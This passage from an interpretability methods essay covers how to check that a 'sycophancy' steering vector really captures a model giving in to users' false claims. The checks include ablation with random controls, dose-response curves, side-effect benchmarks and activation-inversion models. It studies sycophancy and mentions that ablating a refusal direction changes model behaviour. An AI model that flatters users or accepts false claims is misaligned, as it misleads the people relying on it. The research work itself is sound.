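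A usable definition seems possible for a critique. Adding the difference of means at its original length moves the average activation for acceptable answers exactly to the average for criticised ones. A push of that size at least imitates a change that occurs in unsteered conversations, while one five times as long may not. A researcher could therefore restrict steering to the range of projections found in ordinary answers, and check that answers in the upper part of that range give in more. This ties the vector's meaning to what the model does without steering. It doesn't fully answer Hewitt, because a push that is right for the average may still produce an unusual activation in an individual case.

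A vector can also steer well without being the one the model normally uses, and this problem applies to HyperSteer too. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) argues that no one can identify a unique steering vector from behaviour, even with full access to one layer's activations. If later layers ignore the third number of an activation, (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 2) steer identically, although their cosine similarity is only 0.45. Another version of the paper, *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, reports that changes at right angles to the original vector preserved 95% to 100% of its effect.

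The post *I found >800 orthogonal “write code” steering vectors* reports an extreme case, in which 1,558 mutually perpendicular coding vectors were generated for a small Qwen model with 2,048 dimensions. They could all be working through one "code" direction, but only weakly. The squared cosines between a direction and a set of mutually perpendicular vectors can't sum to more than 1, so if all 1,558 were equally similar to the code direction, each would have a cosine similarity of at most 1/√1,558 ≈ 0.025 with it. The vectors would have to be long for such a small component to have an effect.

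### Ablation and dose response

Ablation addresses the critic's question more directly than steering, because it removes something the model computed instead of adding something new. It needs the same random control. For example, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* tested whether refusal training stops models from reporting injected word vectors. Ablating the refusal direction in Gemma3-27B raised the rate of correct reports from 10.8% to 63.8% and the false alarm rate from 0% to 7.3%. Random directions of matching size brought no improvement in most settings, so general disruption is an unlikely explanation.

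The same study shows that a direction can matter without being the whole mechanism. The researchers sorted the word vectors into two groups by how often the model detected them, and took the difference between the groups' averages. They then split every vector into the part along this difference and a remainder. When they replaced the first part of vectors in the more often detected group with that of a vector from the other group, the detection rate fell from 66.1% to 39.0%. Swapping the remainder instead lowered it almost as much, to 44.4%. After ablating a sycophancy vector, a researcher should therefore train a new probe on the remaining activations. If the probe can still detect sycophancy, the model may have another way to represent it.

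In a dose-response test, researchers steer the model at several strengths in both directions. Adding the sycophancy vector should make the model give in more, and subtracting it should make it give in less. The effect doesn't have to be linear. When the researchers in the introspection study moved gradually from the average unnoticed vector (0) past the average noticed one (1), detection followed an S-shaped curve and passed 50% at about 1.15. Someone who tried only a weak push could have wrongly concluded that the direction did nothing.

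Getting the same effect from adding a vector and subtracting it is a warning sign, because "more of the concept" can't explain both results. For 23.3% of pairs of noticed words, the model reported an injected thought both when the researchers added the first word's vector minus the second's and when they added the reverse. Similarly, if adding and subtracting a sycophancy vector both made a model give in less, the vector would probably be disturbing agreement in general. Hewitt's first experiment is also a reason to check for unrelated behaviours at every strength, because a judge that scores only sycophancy would miss them.

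### Side effects

Yang and colleagues built SteerScope, published in October 2026, to measure the damage that steering does. It applies 15 metrics to 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, in two Gemma-2 models. The metrics cover how clearly the requested concept appears, fluency, general knowledge, maths, following instructions, resistance to harmful requests, social bias and truthfulness. The suite also tests how a method's effect depends on its training examples. For each measure of side effects,

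damage = score of the unsteered model − score of the steered model

with the scales arranged so that a higher score is always better.

No activation-steering method expressed the concept more clearly than prompting without also doing more overall damage. One method, which learns a direction and varies its strength from token to token, raised concept expression in the 9-billion-parameter model by 1.30 points on a scale from 0 to 2, with average damage of 0.12 on a normalised scale. Damage generally increased with the effect, but trained interventions tended to have better trade-offs than simpler ones such as the difference of means.

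When steering damages the model's other abilities, the result is ambiguous, because an incoherent model also stops agreeing with users. The damage doesn't disprove a match, since a model may process two concepts together. To account for it, the researcher can strengthen the sycophancy vector and a shuffled-label vector until each reduces fluency by the same amount, then see which one makes the model give in to users less.

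SteerScope's concepts come from SAE labels, so a sycophancy vector needs additional measurements. The most important is whether the model still agrees with users who are right. They should also include compliance with harmful requests, because Tang and colleagues found large changes there when they steered with a hallucination vector. Accuracy on neutral versions of the questions would show whether the model can still work out that 18 − 12 is 6.

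### A second way to extract the vector

If two methods give the same vector, that vector is less likely to be an artefact of either method. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) lists alternatives to the difference of means, such as taking the main direction of variation among the differences between paired prompts, or looking for useful attention heads and finding a direction in each.

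Two good methods can still find different directions for the same concept. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* distinguishes patterns from filters. A pattern is the direction in which activations move when the concept changes, and the difference of means estimates it. A probe learns a filter, which is the direction from which the concept is easiest to read.

Suppose giving in adds (1, 1) to the activation, while praise adds (0, 1) and varies independently. The pattern for giving in is then (1, 1), but the best filter is (1, 0), because the first number depends only on giving in and the second also depends on praise. Their cosine similarity is 0.71, yet both are correct. The paper favours the pattern for specifying a concept. The filter might be more accurate for deciding whether the model gave in on a particular answer.

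Comparing the vectors' scores is therefore more informative than comparing their angles. A researcher can score the same held-out answers with both vectors and check whether the rankings match, especially for cases where the user was right. Braun's results also support this approach. He compared vectors from seven types of prompt, and those for the same behaviour pointed in different directions but steered about equally well.

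Agreement between two methods is the strongest evidence when the second also uses new examples. If every sycophantic answer in the dataset begins with "You're right", a probe and a difference of means may produce matching vectors because both detect that phrase. For the sycophancy complaint, one vector could come from answers written under system prompts and the other from ordinary conversations, sorted by whether the model gave in to the user.

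### Turning the vector back into text

All these tests start with a guess about what the vector means. A researcher can also start from the vector and look for text that activates it, usually by searching a large collection of passages, though the collection may not contain a good example.

De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, train a model to write the examples instead. They call it a maximally activating example metamodel (MAEM). Like the verbaliser in a natural language autoencoder, it starts as a copy of the model under study and receives the vector at a placeholder token. It first learns from pairs of vectors and matching texts. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for text x whose activations h_t point the same way as the vector v at some token t:

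score = max over t of cos(v, h_t(x))

If a text has three tokens with similarities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, its score is 0.6, the highest of the three. The activations used for the score come from the original model, without the inserted vector, so anyone with access to that model can run the text through it and check the result. A natural language autoencoder's description can't be checked as directly, because its score depends on a second trained network.

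The team tested the method on Qwen3.6-27B with difference-of-means vectors for 334 concepts. For each vector, a judge model read eight generated texts and chose the best match from ten concept descriptions. It was right for 95.8% of the vectors, compared with 92.8% when it read descriptions from a natural language autoencoder and 61.4% when it read passages from a search of 10 million tokens. When the judge read texts written for a different vector, it never picked the original concept. On trained vectors for 119 behaviours and opinions, which are closer to most complaints, the judge was right 83.7% of the time.

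A forward pass confirms that a text activates the vector, but a reader may still misunderstand why. The score also depends on a single token, so most of the text may be irrelevant. The generated texts are less varied than real ones, and feature descriptions based on them matched only 38% of the real passages that activated a feature, compared with 71% for descriptions based on the search. The metamodel also failed to activate about 11% of SAE features in eight attempts. Features for lists and tables were much harder to activate than features for topics. De Schamphelaere and colleagues suspect that for some features a single direction doesn't contain enough information about the context. Giving in could have the same problem, because it depends on what the user claimed and whether the claim was true.

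For the sycophancy complaint, a researcher could give the generated texts to a judge that hasn't seen the critique. The judge would choose between descriptions such as "accepts a false claim", "accepts a true claim", "praises the user" and "follows an instruction to misbehave". If the judge chose "follows an instruction to misbehave", the vector would probably have picked up the system prompts. If the judge chose "accepts a false claim", the researcher could make the user's claim in each text true, for example by changing "18 − 12 is 5" to "18 − 12 is 6", adjust the reply to match, and run the text through the model again. If the vector's score stayed the same, the vector would be detecting agreement with the user, whether or not the claim is true.
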